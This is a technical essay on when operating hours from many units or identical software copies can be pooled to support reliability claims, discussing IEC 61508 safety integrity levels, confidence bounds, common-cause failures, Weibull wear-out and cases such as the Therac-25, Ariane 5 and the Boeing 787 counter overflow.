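# Pooling operating experience across many installations and identical copies

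## What a pooled operating record is and what is claimed from it

A pooled operating record is the combined operating time and failures of several items of equipment. If ten pumps each run for a thousand hours and two of them break down, the pooled record is ten thousand hours with two failures. Makers and assessors of safety-related systems use such totals as evidence that a product is reliable enough for work in which its failure could hurt someone. Several industries call this argument "proven in use". Pooling is appealing because a large fleet gathers in weeks the hours that a single item would need decades to gather.

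The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, was dangerous even while its operating record looked clean. It gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) worked out what a supplier could have claimed for it on 2 June 1985, the day before the first incident. The machine had been in use since 1982, with 11 units in all. Schäbe and Braband had no published running times, so they assumed 20 unit-years of use, with 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day, which makes 100,000 treatments. They placed half of this use before the first accident and arrived at about 50,000 hours without a failure. They cite a minimum of 300,000 such hours for the lowest grade of reliability in IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems.

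The exposure figure is their assumption, and the calculation contains an error. It converts 50,000 treatments, half of the 100,000 total, into 50,000 hours without stating how long a treatment lasts. If each took an hour, treating 20 patients would take 20 hours of every working day. The conclusion still holds, because ten unit-years come to 87,600 hours even counting every night and weekend, which is less than a third of the hours needed to support the weakest claim.

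Two of the causes were software faults that had been in the machines from the start, including all through the clean hours. One appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators needed some practice before they could type that fast. The other involved a variable that determined whether the program ran its safety checks. The program added one to this variable when it should have set it to a fixed value, so the variable occasionally overflowed to zero and the program skipped the checks.

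### Units, faults and failures

A *fault* is a defect in the design, the code or the hardware, and it may have no effect for years. A *trigger* is the input or condition that turns a fault into a failure. A *failure* is an event in which the equipment does not do what it should. In the Therac-25, the badly handled variable was a fault, its return to zero at the wrong moment was a trigger, and the skipped safety check was a failure.

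A *unit* is one item whose operating time and failures are recorded, such as a device, a vehicle or one running instance of a program. A *copy* is a unit that runs the same software as another unit. A *site* is an installation or location whose units share conditions of use and maintenance, such as a hospital or a power station. Operating time is measured in *unit-hours*. One unit running for ten hours accumulates ten unit-hours, and so do ten units running for one hour each. Much of what follows is about whether those two records are equally informative.

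Two measures express how often a unit fails. The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit-hour, and suits equipment that works all the time. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that a system fails when called upon once, and suits equipment that mostly stands by. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the household fuse as an example of a device with both kinds of function. Its continuous function is to carry current within limits, and its on-demand function is to break the circuit when the current exceeds them. Showing that a fuse is reliable would require a record of its hours in service for the continuous function and of the overloads it met for the on-demand function.

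### Random and systematic failures

Bearings wear out and capacitors break down one unit at a time, at moments that depend on the material, the load and how people use the equipment. Engineers call these *random* hardware failures. A *systematic* failure comes from a fault in the design or software, which every copy shares. Schäbe and Braband treat hardware design faults like software errors, because both are present from delivery and have no effect until something external triggers them. Replacing the failed unit fixes a worn bearing but not a design fault, because the new unit has the same fault.

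Systematic software failures can be given a rate because the program's inputs vary. Ladkin and Littlewood start from the fact that a program with no random element always produces the same output from the same inputs, so it is either always right or always wrong on any given input. If inputs arrive with a stable pattern of frequencies, the few that the program gets wrong turn up at irregular moments, and the failures look random from outside. The probability of failure on demand is then the probability that an input drawn from that pattern is one the program gets wrong. This probability depends on both the program and its use, so it can change when the use changes even if the code stays the same.

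The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes IEC 61508, is more reserved about such figures. In the introduction to Part 7 of the standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), it states that one cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. A maker may still claim to meet the numerical target for a safety function by meeting all the standard's requirements, which for software largely concern how it is developed. Ladkin and Littlewood argue, however, that if a safety function has a numerical target, the software that carries out part of it inherits one, and they know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately shown an assessor that the software meets it.

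### Who adds up hours, and why

Suppliers of existing components have the clearest motive to argue from operating experience. Schäbe and Braband list three situations in which they need to: an off-the-shelf product is to go into a safety system, a product is certified under some other standard, or a product certified for modest demands is to meet higher ones. Nobody can go back and develop such a product under the right rules, but it has an operating history, which may be long. Ladkin and Littlewood mention process-control software in wide use across Europe whose makers did not follow IEC 61508 at all. Assessors meet such cases in the process industry and on the railways. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related railway signalling electronics, recommends one million operating hours and at least two years' experience for the two highest grades.

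Nuclear risk analysts combine records from many plants because a pump or an emergency diesel generator may fail so seldom at one plant that its failure rate can hardly be estimated from that plant's record alone. Operators of vehicle fleets add up distance or driving time across all their vehicles. A developer of AI agents can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and so can collect operating hours faster than plant or fleet operators can.

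IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels*, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each with a maximum failure rate for a safety function. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the failure-free hours that would support a claim to each level for a function in continuous use. Roughly, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were at or above the maximum, a failure-free record this long would occur no more than about one time in twenty. The last column converts the 95% figure into years for a single unit running continuously.

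| Level | Ceiling, failures per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | One unit, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 years |

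No one can observe a single unit for 340 years, but a thousand units accumulate that much operating time in about four months if their hours can simply be added.

For functions that act on demand, the requirement is counted in demands rather than hours, and the numbers are far smaller. Ladkin gives 30 failure-free demands for SIL 1 and 30,000 for SIL 4 at 95% confidence, or 46,000 for SIL 4 at 99%. The standard's per-demand targets are for functions in what it terms low demand mode, and a machine treating 20 patients a day is nowhere near that. But somebody has to choose between hours and demands, because a pooled total does not show which applies. This makes the slip in the Therac-25 sum more serious than it first looks. If a supplier in June 1985 had counted each of the 50,000 treatments as a demand, the same record that falls short of SIL 1 by the hour would have passed SIL 4 at 99% confidence.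 Even after the accidents, the observed rate of six overdoses in 100,000 treatments is below the SIL 4 ceiling of one failure in 10,000 demands.

### What Annex D of IEC 61508-7 offers

Annex D of Part 7 of the standard sets out a probabilistic approach for existing software, with tables of the operating history needed for each safety integrity level. The tables treat functions in low demand separately from those in high demand or continuous use. The annex is informative, which means it is guidance and not binding. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, it offers "initial guidelines", uses the standard mathematics of independent trials and constant-rate events, and includes advice that only people competent in statistical analysis should use it.

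Ladkin and Littlewood think the annex helps neither competent readers nor anyone else. It contains much less than a basic statistics course, so competent readers don't need it, and it doesn't make clear what a developer must establish before the tables apply. Assessors have told Ladkin that a sizeable number of developers want to "put in the numbers" and read off a safety integrity level (SIL). A typical client proposes to run a SIL 3 function on a particular operating system and produces logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function, over three times the figure in the table. Ladkin and Littlewood reply that the figure holds only if future inputs follow the same distribution as the logged ones and the logs caught every failure. They doubt that anyone could show that the distributions match for something as complicated as an operating system. Schäbe and Braband are less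 concerned about the mathematics, which they find holds under quite general conditions. They say the difficulty is in checking that a given product meets those conditions, and they also call the annex controversial.

That was in 2015, when a revision was already under way. The second edition, from 2010, is still in force in late 2026. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, an entry in an online catalogue of standards, lists the third edition of Part 7 as in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. It also mentions a revised Annex D on "proven in use", with new wording, explanations and examples. The 61508 Association, whose members take part in revising the standard, says on its page *Standards Development* that it expects the new edition in early 2027.

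### Three claims from one total

People draw at least three different conclusions from a pooled total, often without saying which: about the average unit, about the units at one site, or about the chance that many units fail together. The same operating hours can be good evidence about the average unit but nearly worthless for the other two.

The most modest of these claims is an average failure rate across the fleet. Schäbe and Braband say this requires what any good statistical sample needs. The units and their surroundings must be similar and typical of the intended use, and somebody must record every failure and all the time in use, including when a unit is out of service. Ladkin adds that one failure may mask another, and that the masked failure also counts. An unrecognised overdose would have gone into the Therac-25 total as a failure-free treatment.

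A hospital or plant about to install the equipment wants to know what failure rate to expect at its own site. Suppose ten sites have each logged 100,000 unit-hours, with ten failures in total, all at one site. The pooled rate is one failure per 100,000 unit-hours, but the site with the failures has ten times that rate, and the other nine have had none in 900,000 unit-hours. The pooled rate therefore describes every site poorly. To claim a rate for one site, an assessor needs that site's own record, or some knowledge of how much sites differ and where this one falls.

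A pooled record may not cover the conditions of a new setting. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation subsystem, including its software, from Ariane 4. On its first flight, in June 1996, Ariane 5 accelerated sideways much harder than Ariane 4 ever had, a number grew too large for the software to convert, and the computer crashed. Schäbe and Braband suppose that the subsystem worked without error on all 116 Ariane 4 missions, a count that runs to 2003 and so includes flights after the accident. At about an hour per mission, that record was far too short to support any safety integrity level. A longer Ariane 4 record would not have helped either, because the conditions that triggered the failure did not occur on Ariane 4 flights.

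The back-up computer on that flight crashed as well. What matters here is how many units fail at once, which a total of unit-hours does not show. If a thousand copies each run for a thousand hours and fail ten times between them, the failure rate is one in 100,000 hours whether the failures fall on ten different days or ten copies stop in the same minute. The difference is very important to someone who relies on one copy to take over from another. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst needs the times and causes of the failures and, above all, some account of which triggers can reach several copies together. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, the third edition of Part 2 of the standard will introduce requirements on *common-cause failures*, in which several units fail from one shared cause.

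Copies with the same faults can be good evidence about each other when each receives different inputs and so tests the common software under different conditions. If the copies also receive the same inputs, a failure-free hour on a second copy adds little to the evidence from the first. Copies can also share an input that triggers a fault without anyone knowing about it. Ladkin describes software whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. No number of hours logged away from a jammer could have revealed this dependence, and a jammer near a site with fifty copies could have stopped all fifty.

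## When hours from different units can be added

The failure-free hours in the table of safety integrity levels come from a short calculation. It works for a single unit and, under three conditions, for a fleet.

### From a clean record to a bound on the failure rate

Suppose a unit has a constant failure rate of r failures per hour. Its chance of failing in a very short interval, such as a second, is r times the length of the interval, and its chance of surviving is one minus that. To run for t hours without failing, it has to survive every one of these intervals. Multiplying the survival chances gives exp(-rt), where exp is the exponential function. A unit that fails once per 1,000 hours on average therefore has a chance of exp(-1), or about 37%, of running for 1,000 hours without a failure.

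Now take several units that run for t1, t2, t3 hours and so on. If all of them have the same rate r, and their outcomes are independent for any given value of r, the chance that none of them fails is the product of their separate chances:

exp(-r t1) × exp(-r t2) × exp(-r t3) × … = exp(-r (t1 + t2 + t3 + …)) = exp(-rT)

T is the total number of unit-hours. The whole mathematical case for pooling is that the individual times have dropped out. Under these assumptions, an assessor who knows T learns nothing more about r from how many hours each unit ran.

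To get a claim from a failure-free record, the assessor finds the failure rate r at which the chance of such a record, exp(-rT), falls to a set limit, usually 5%. Setting exp(-rT) = 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, which is 2.996, so r is almost exactly 3/T. This is the 95% *confidence bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at that level of confidence. The 99% bound is ln 100/T, or about 4.6/T. For functions that act on demand, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 - p)^n, where p is the probability of failure on demand. For small p this is very nearly exp(-pn), so the 95% bound is about 3/n.

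If 1,000 units run for 3,000 hours each, T is 3 million hours. If no unit has failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is one failure per million hours, which is the upper limit for SIL 2.

Sources differ on which edge of the band they use to set the required hours. SIL 2 covers rates from one in 10 million to one in a million. The figures from Ladkin and Littlewood are enough to show that a function's rate is below the upper edge. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the table from Annex D of the standard with 30 million hours for SIL 2 and 300 million for SIL 3, which is what the lower edge requires. By that reading, the client's 100 million logged hours would be too few for SIL 3, however good the logs were.

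A record that contains failures needs one more step. The number of failures in T hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean rT, so the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is

exp(-rT) × (1 + rT + (rT)²/2 + … + (rT)^k/k!)

Setting this to 5% and solving for rT gives the bounds below. The last column applies them to the fleet with 3 million hours.

| Failures in the record | 95% bound | Bound for 3 million hours |
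|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/T | 1.0 per million hours |
| 1 | 4.74/T | 1.6 per million hours |
| 2 | 6.30/T | 2.1 per million hours |
| 5 | 10.51/T | 3.5 per million hours |
| 10 | 16.96/T | 5.7 per million hours |

One failure weakens the evidence but does not eliminate it. The 1,000 units could regain the bound of one per million by running for about 73 more days, as long as nothing else fails and nobody changes the software.

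Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. But the calculation gives the chance of the record for a given failure rate, while their description is about the chance of a rate given the record. To get from one to the other, an assessor needs a prior, which is a view of how plausible each rate was before seeing the record. If all rates were equally plausible at the start, a failure-free record gives the same bound of 3/T on either reading. An assessor who starts with more weight on high rates will need more failure-free hours to support the same claim.

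### The three conditions

The derivation depends on three assumptions:

- All units have the same failure rate.
- That rate stays constant over time.
- The units are independent given the rate. For someone who already knows r, one unit's outcome contains no further information about another's.

If the rates differ between units, the exponent becomes r1t1 + r2t2 and so on, and 3/T bounds the average rate, weighted by running time. So a total of failure-free hours can still support a claim about the fleet average, though not about a particular unit.

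Total operating hours don't show how old the units were, which matters if the failure rate changes with age, as it can when bearings wear or memory fills up. A thousand units that have each run for 3,000 hours provide no evidence about failures after 3,000 hours.

Independence given the rate causes the most confusion, because copies of one program so obviously have something in common.

### A shared fault and a shared trigger

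Identical copies all contain the same faults, but this does not violate the independence condition. One copy's record is relevant to another only because they share those faults.

Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, represents a program's operating history as draws with replacement from an urn of white and black balls. Each draw stands for one run of the program, and a black ball stands for a failure. The model can be extended to a fleet by having a thousand people draw from the same urn without knowing the proportion of black balls. If the first 500 all draw white, everyone will expect the next person to draw white too. The earlier draws affect this expectation only because they are evidence about the proportion, so someone who already knew it would learn nothing from them about the next draw. If each person drew from a separate urn filled by someone different, one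 person's white balls would be no guide to what the others would draw.

If one person draws a single ball and a thousand people write down its colour, the record has a thousand entries from only one draw. The same thing happens when a trigger reaches every copy at the same time.

Suppose that each of the 1,000 copies runs for 3,000 hours and that every trigger affects all of them at once. The chance that the fleet gets through without a failure is then exp(-3,000r), the same as for a single copy, so the other 999 copies add no evidence. The 95% bound is 3/3,000, or one failure per 1,000 hours, which is a thousand times weaker than the bound from the pooled total. In most real fleets, some triggers are common to all copies and others are not, so the loss of evidence is partial.

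Daniels and Tudor give an example of a program that handles 29 February wrongly. If someone starts it on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day. Their example involves one copy, but a thousand copies started together would accumulate 35 million failure-free hours, more than the 30 million that Ladkin gives for SIL 3 at 95% confidence, and would then all fail on 29 February.

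Daniels and Tudor also describe a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter returns to zero on the 65,536th run and the output is wrong. Every copy again has the fault, but each has its own counter, whereas all copies in the earlier example have the same calendar. If the owners started their copies at different times, the oldest copy reaches the limit first, and its failure is a warning about the rest. The failure rate is far from constant in both examples, so 3/T does not strictly apply to either.

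### How a deterministic program comes to fail at random

A deterministic program has no random element, but its failures look random because its inputs vary. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) suppose that K inputs arrive per hour and that each has the same small chance p of being one the program gets wrong. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is then 1 - (1 - p)^(Kt), which is very close to 1 - exp(-Kpt), the formula for a constant failure rate r = Kp.

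The two factors also show how demanding a low hourly failure rate is. A control program that reads ten inputs a second processes 36,000 an hour. To fail no more than once per million hours, it can mishandle at most about three inputs in 100 billion.

The output of most programs also depends on earlier inputs. Schäbe and Braband therefore treat the output as determined by the whole sequence of inputs since the program started, and divide all possible sequences into those that give a correct result and those that give an incorrect one. As inputs arrive, the growing sequence occasionally enters the incorrect set. If that set is small and the inputs keep the same statistical pattern, the times between these entries follow an exponential distribution, which means the failure rate is constant.

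Schäbe and Braband support this picture with a limit theorem that Grigelionis published in 1963. Each error in the software has its own counter, which goes up by one whenever that error causes a failure. The gaps between one error's failures may follow any distribution, provided that they are independent of each other. The system's total failure count is the sum of the counters. As the number of counters grows, this total approaches a Poisson process, in which events occur at a constant rate λ and the past does not affect the future. This requires that the individual rates add up to λ, that the counters are independent, and that the chance of any particular counter moving during a given period shrinks towards zero. Schäbe and Braband compare the result with the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution whatever the distribution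 of each.

In practice, they say, this comes down to four assumptions:

- Something outside the software, which one can regard as random, triggers the errors.
- Each error causes failures only rarely, and different errors do so independently.
- The triggering process does not change over time.
- After a failure, the system restarts and carries on.

Some of the best evidence on whether software has many errors that each show up rarely comes from figures Adams published in 1984 on the faults in nine IBM software products. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces them. About a third of the faults were so obscure that each would appear only once in about 5,000 years. This is also an argument for pooling, since 5,000 independent copies would run into such a fault about once a year. But in the first of the nine products, the two most active classes contained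 less than 2% of the faults, and multiplying the shares by the rates shows that they would produce about two thirds of the failures. When a few faults dominate like this, the averaging that the theorem relies on is weaker. Debugging helps because it tends to remove the active faults first.

Schäbe and Braband apply the theorem to different errors within one system. The mathematics also applies to a sum over copies, with one counter per copy, if the copies fail rarely and independently. They list "singularity" among the standard assumptions behind a Poisson process, meaning that two events almost never fall within the same narrow interval. They say it needs no discussion, because any system with reasonable operational experience will satisfy it. That is fair for a single system, which has to restart before it can fail again. For a fleet, singularity has to be discussed first, because one trigger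 that reaches a thousand copies produces a thousand failures in the same minute.

They use the theorem to derive the sampling requirements described earlier, and add that the environment must influence the units at random. A bug fix usually turns a product into a different one for this purpose, so the hours before the fix no longer count. They also want standards committees to keep the requirements to a minimum and let assessors check that these are met. They approvingly quote a 1975 paper whose conclusion gave the reliability engineer "carte blanche" to assume a Poisson distribution.

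### How closely future use must match the record

Littlewood wrote that 1975 paper, so it is a little surprising that the conditions he and Ladkin drew up forty years later are so much stricter. Schäbe and Braband ask for similar environments, whereas Ladkin and Littlewood require the distribution of inputs in future use to be identical to that in the record, and they say explicitly that similarity is not enough.

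They justify this with an example. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it no longer does its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The developer knows the combination, but the customer may not. The operating history does not include it, because nobody regards maintenance as operation. If the combination occasionally occurs at the customer's plant, the software fails each time, even though the inputs otherwise match the history.

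They also require the program to be deterministic and to begin each run from a defined initial state, with nothing left over from earlier runs. The operating system with 100 million logged hours also has difficulty meeting these requirements. Ladkin and Littlewood see only one way to divide its operation into separate trials, by counting everything from boot-up to shut-down as one run. All the inputs during that run, with their relative timing, then make up a single input in the mathematical sense. Hardly any such sequence will ever occur twice, and the logged ones are a tiny fraction of those possible. Some operating systems also do not start each run afresh. The Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uninitialised at boot-up and uses whatever is there to seed its random-number generator, so one run can affect the next.

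Ladkin and Littlewood go too far in concluding that exactly the logged sequences would have to occur again in future use. Statistical inference normally requires only that future inputs come from the distribution that produced the logged ones. A poll of a thousand voters can be informative about an election in which millions of other people vote, because the thousand are a sample from the same population. Their practical doubt that anyone could show the two distributions to match still stands, and it is a serious objection.

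How much deviation from "identical" is tolerable depends on the strength of the claim. If a small share of future inputs falls outside the pattern in the record, at worst the program gets all of them wrong, and the chance of failure per input rises by that share. For the control program with 36,000 inputs an hour and a target of one failure per million hours, a deviation of three in 100 billion would use up the allowance, so the pattern of inputs must be almost exactly identical. For a protection system that may fail once in a thousand demands, a deviation of one in 10,000 would do little harm.

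The condition on memory is also less strict than it sounds. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a function that reacts when a temperature rises too fast, which it can detect only by storing earlier readings. They split it into one part that calculates the rate of rise from the readings and a second part, without memory, that acts on this rate. The mathematics applies to the second part. Some protection systems in nuclear power stations return to their initial state after every demand, so each demand is a separate trial. In his paper on the urn model, Ladkin shows that any deterministic program that always starts from the same state qualifies, however it uses memory while running and whatever the distribution of its inputs. He adds that it may well be possible to relax the conditions further. His strict conditions are therefore sufficient for the calculation, but he does not claim to have shown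 that all of them are necessary.

### The dispute over hours and systematic faults

Some engineers reject the whole approach because IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a book chapter on the standard, describes how people infer from this that software failures are not random and that statistics therefore has no role in analysing them.

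Squair (2013) posed a thought experiment in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list. A program has a fatal fault that testing has missed, and by luck nothing in its operating environment triggers it. It could run there for a year or a thousand years without failing. Its hours of operation would then carry no weight as evidence, however many there were. Squair asked what the right unit of exposure was, if not time.

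Ladkin (2013) replied in the same thread that anything that depends on random inputs is itself random, including failures from systematic faults. One hour without a failure gives a 95% upper bound of three failures per hour, and a thousand hours without a failure lower it to three per thousand hours. After a single failure-free hour, the confidence in a claimed rate below one failure per million hours would be one in a million.

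If the environment never triggers the program's fatal fault, the failure rate in that environment is zero, and a low bound is correct. The hours are evidence of the program's failure rate in a certain kind of use, but Squair is right that they are no evidence that the fault is absent. Anyone who takes them as evidence of more than that rate will be in danger as soon as the use changes.

Squair also asked whether 300 hours in one environment should count the same as 100 hours in each of three. This is probably the best question in the thread for pooling across sites. Ladkin replied that the second record is 100 hours from each of three different distributions. One could superimpose them, but the only reason to do so would be if one planned to use the software in an environment with exactly that mixture. A buyer with a single site seldom plans to do that.

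Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who has written widely on software accidents, agreed with Squair. Ladkin had called the statistical argument well rehearsed and universally accepted, and Leveson (2013) replied that repeating an argument does not prove it. She knew of no empirical evaluation of whether the method works in practice, but she knew of many counter-examples, including Ariane 5. Ladkin (2013) objected that Ariane 5 did not refute the method because its inputs did not overlap with Ariane 4's, which put the case outside the method's conditions. Leveson answered that only one point in perhaps thousands was different.

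Leveson's most useful point is that a package can run millions of times without every statement in it running that often. The error-handling code at fault on Ariane 5 had, according to Leveson, run very few times on Ariane 4, possibly once. Suppose an error-handling routine has run ten times without a failure in 100 million hours of operation. Those ten runs are the only evidence about the routine itself, and at 95% confidence it could still fail about one time in four. The bound for the whole program holds as long as the errors that trigger the routine stay equally rare, but it would not apply at a site where they are frequent.

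Littlewood had partly addressed the lack of empirical checks thirteen years earlier. He cites work by Dyer and by Musa in which later operation confirmed predictions from testing, and he describes the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has about 100,000 lines of code. Being 99% confident that such a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands requires about 46,000 demands without a failure, and engineers ran a test on that scale at Sizewell. The evidence available for licensing was weaker because its tests did not represent real demands in the right proportions. Experts agreed that the evidence as a whole supported a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands, instead of the one in 10,000 originally required.

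Daniels and Tudor cite Ladkin and Littlewood's version of this reply but are not persuaded. They accept that each run of a program either succeeds or fails, but deny that the chance of success is the same each time. The counter and the leap year are two of their reasons. Another is that faults cluster. In one numerical library, around 80% of the components had no faults, so a component with one fault is more likely to have others. They allow that a simple interlock without stored data might meet the condition.

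The table of bounds above shows that a record with failures still supports a claim, so they overstate their case when they say that the models require a record without failures. The count restarts only when the program is repaired. Because a repair can introduce a new fault, Littlewood also recommends the conservative course of treating the repaired program as a new one.

Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on careful development, with mathematical proof wherever possible (Tudor's company, D-RisQ, develops a tool for this). As evidence that careful development works, they point to nearly thirty years of service with the aviation software standard DO-178B and its successor, and to a world fleet of 27,012 commercial jets. No aircraft loss in passenger service has been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. But this evidence is itself a pooled operating record that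 mixes many types of aircraft and many programs. It supports a claim about the average product of the process, which is all that Littlewood thinks such evidence can do, and the next program may be better or worse than that average.

The two camps disagree less in practice than they seem to. Ladkin conceded to Leveson that the method's explicit assumptions mostly make it impractical for real software and systems. He blames the shortage of good data, while she suspects the assumptions themselves, but neither would accept the typical supplier's logbook as evidence. The method is best justified for protection functions that reset after each demand and have modest targets.

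### Many replicates at the same time

Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA, asked how long it would take to measure the reliability of a system on which lives depend. They took as their target a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. If n replicates run side by side and a new one replaces each that fails, the expected time until the r-th failure (here r is a number of failures, no longer a rate) is the mean time to failure multiplied by r/n. For the first failure this gives:

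| Replicates on test | Expected duration | Total unit-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 10 billion |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 10 billion |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 10 billion |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 10 billion |

Adding replicates shortens the calendar time proportionally but doesn't change the total test hours. Even this total is too small for a firm conclusion. Butler and Finelli point out that a test that stops at the first failure carries very large risks of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one. By the 3/T rule, 95% confidence that the rate is at most one failure per 10 billion hours would require 30 billion failure-free hours.

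The formula r = Kp gives one way to reduce the time without more replicates. A system that receives few inputs in operation can be tested on many years' worth of them quickly. If every test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs per second needs over a million years to reach its first expected failure, but one with a single input per month needs 16 days. This is why a test of 46,000 demands was feasible at Sizewell, while no comparable test is available for flight control, where inputs arrive continuously.

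Butler and Finelli regarded the table as proof that such testing is hopeless, because the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allowed testing more than ten at once. This limit no longer applies to software that runs on ordinary computers. A million copies would accumulate 30 billion hours in about three and a half years, so the conditions for adding their hours now matter more. The formula gives the same result for 10,000 replicates run for 114 years as for one replicate run for over a million years, which is correct only if the failure rate does not depend on how long a replicate has been running. Daniels and Tudor object that a million copies that run for an hour each give no confidence that the software will run for two hours.

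## Why many short runs do not equal one long run

Daniels and Tudor's objection about the million one-hour runs is right whenever the failure rate depends on how long a unit has been running. If the rate rises with running time, many short runs overstate the reliability of a long one. If the rate falls, a few long runs overstate the reliability of a unit that has just started.

### The Weibull model

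Engineers often describe a changing failure rate with the Weibull model, in which a unit's chance of surviving t hours is exp(-(t/c)^b). The characteristic life c is the time by which about 63% of units have failed. The failure rate rises with running time if the shape parameter b is above 1, falls if b is below 1, and is constant if b = 1, as the 3/T bound assumes.

*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example of car fuel pumps for which b is 1.5 and c is 8,000 hours. A pump that runs 800 hours a year has about a 30% chance of failing within five years. By the same formula, its chance of failing in the first year is 3%. Five new pumps that each run for a year therefore have an 85% chance of completing their combined 4,000 hours without a failure, compared with 70% for a single pump that runs 4,000 hours.

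For n units that each run t hours, the chance of no failures is exp(-n(t/c)^b), so the evidence in a failure-free record is proportional to n × t^b rather than to the total n × t. The table applies this to 100,000 unit-hours gathered in two ways. Its last two columns give the 95% bound on the chance that a new unit fails within its first 1,000 hours.

| Shape b | n × t^b, 1,000 units for 100 hours | n × t^b, one unit for 100,000 hours | Bound from the short runs | Bound from the long run |
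|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 316 | 0.9% | 26% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 10 million | 10 billion | 26% | 0.03% |

When b = 2, the long run provides 1,000 times as much evidence as the short runs combined. When b = 0.5, the short runs combined provide about 32 times as much as the long run.

A value of b above 1 describes wear-out, in which parts such as bearings and seals fail more often as they age. A thousand units that each stop at 100 hours never get old enough to show it. A value below 1 describes early-life failure, such as a bad solder joint that fails within days. A single unit goes through its first days only once, so even a long run of one unit is poor evidence about whether the next new unit will fail early.

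Many products go through both phases, with a long period of roughly constant failure rate in between. NIST says the early phase lasts several weeks to a few months and most systems spend most of their lives in the flat period. This is the best practical justification for adding hours across units, but it applies only to units in the flat period.

Test planners use the same formula to trade the number of units against test time. ReliaSoft, which makes test-planning software, uses it to find combinations of sample size and test duration that would demonstrate a required reliability if no units fail. Halving the length of each run requires four times as many units if b is 2, but only about 1.4 times as many if b is 0.5.

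The planner has to know b, and nobody can estimate it from a record without failures. Huang and Porter, who worked on rocket engines at Rocketdyne, address this in *Lower Bound on Reliability for Weibull Distribution* by calculating the claim for every possible b and keeping the weakest. In one of their examples, 16 units had run for between 9 and 40 cycles without a failure. At 50% confidence, this record supports a 95% chance of lasting 28 cycles, whatever b is. Assuming a constant failure rate would have given 29, so not knowing b shortens the claim by only one cycle in this example.

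That works because 28 cycles is well within the range of the record. For a time beyond the longest run, Huang and Porter's formula gives no guarantee, since the reliability it supports falls towards zero as b increases. Anyone who claims a reliability for such a time must assume a value of b.

### Faults that build up while a program runs

A running program's state can deteriorate, even though its code does not wear out. A program with a memory leak reserves memory and never releases it. If it loses one megabyte an hour and has 4,000 to spare, it will run for 4,000 hours and then fail. Rounding errors can also accumulate, as can mistakes that an AI agent carries forward through a long session. A restart usually clears whatever has built up.

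A counter that overflows at a fixed time is an extreme case of wear-out, equivalent to a very large b. Even with b = 20, a run half as long as another provides only about a millionth as much evidence. With an actual overflow, runs that end before the overflow time provide no evidence about it.

A large fleet doesn't give much warning of such a fault either. According to *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), the first failure among n units follows the same Weibull model with characteristic life c/n^(1/b). For 1,000 units started together, the first failure's characteristic life is about a thirtieth of c if b is 2, which leaves plenty of time to react, but 71% of c if b is 20. With an overflow, all the units fail at the same moment.

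The Boeing 787 had a fault of this kind in its electrical system. In a directive published in the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a software counter in the airplane's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, putting the affected unit into a failsafe mode. If the airplane's four main units had all started at the same time, they would all enter this mode at the same time, and the airplane would lose all alternating-current power regardless of the phase of flight. The FAA did not give the size of the counter, but 248 days fits a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which would overflow after 2^31 counts, or 248.55 days.

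Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing, and ordinary service might not have revealed it for a long time. The FAA counted 28 of these airplanes on the US register, with 112 main control units in total. If operators had kept the airplanes powered except for a brief, complete shutdown once a month, the units would have accumulated nearly a million unit-hours a year, but none would have run continuously for more than an eighth of the time needed to reach the overflow.

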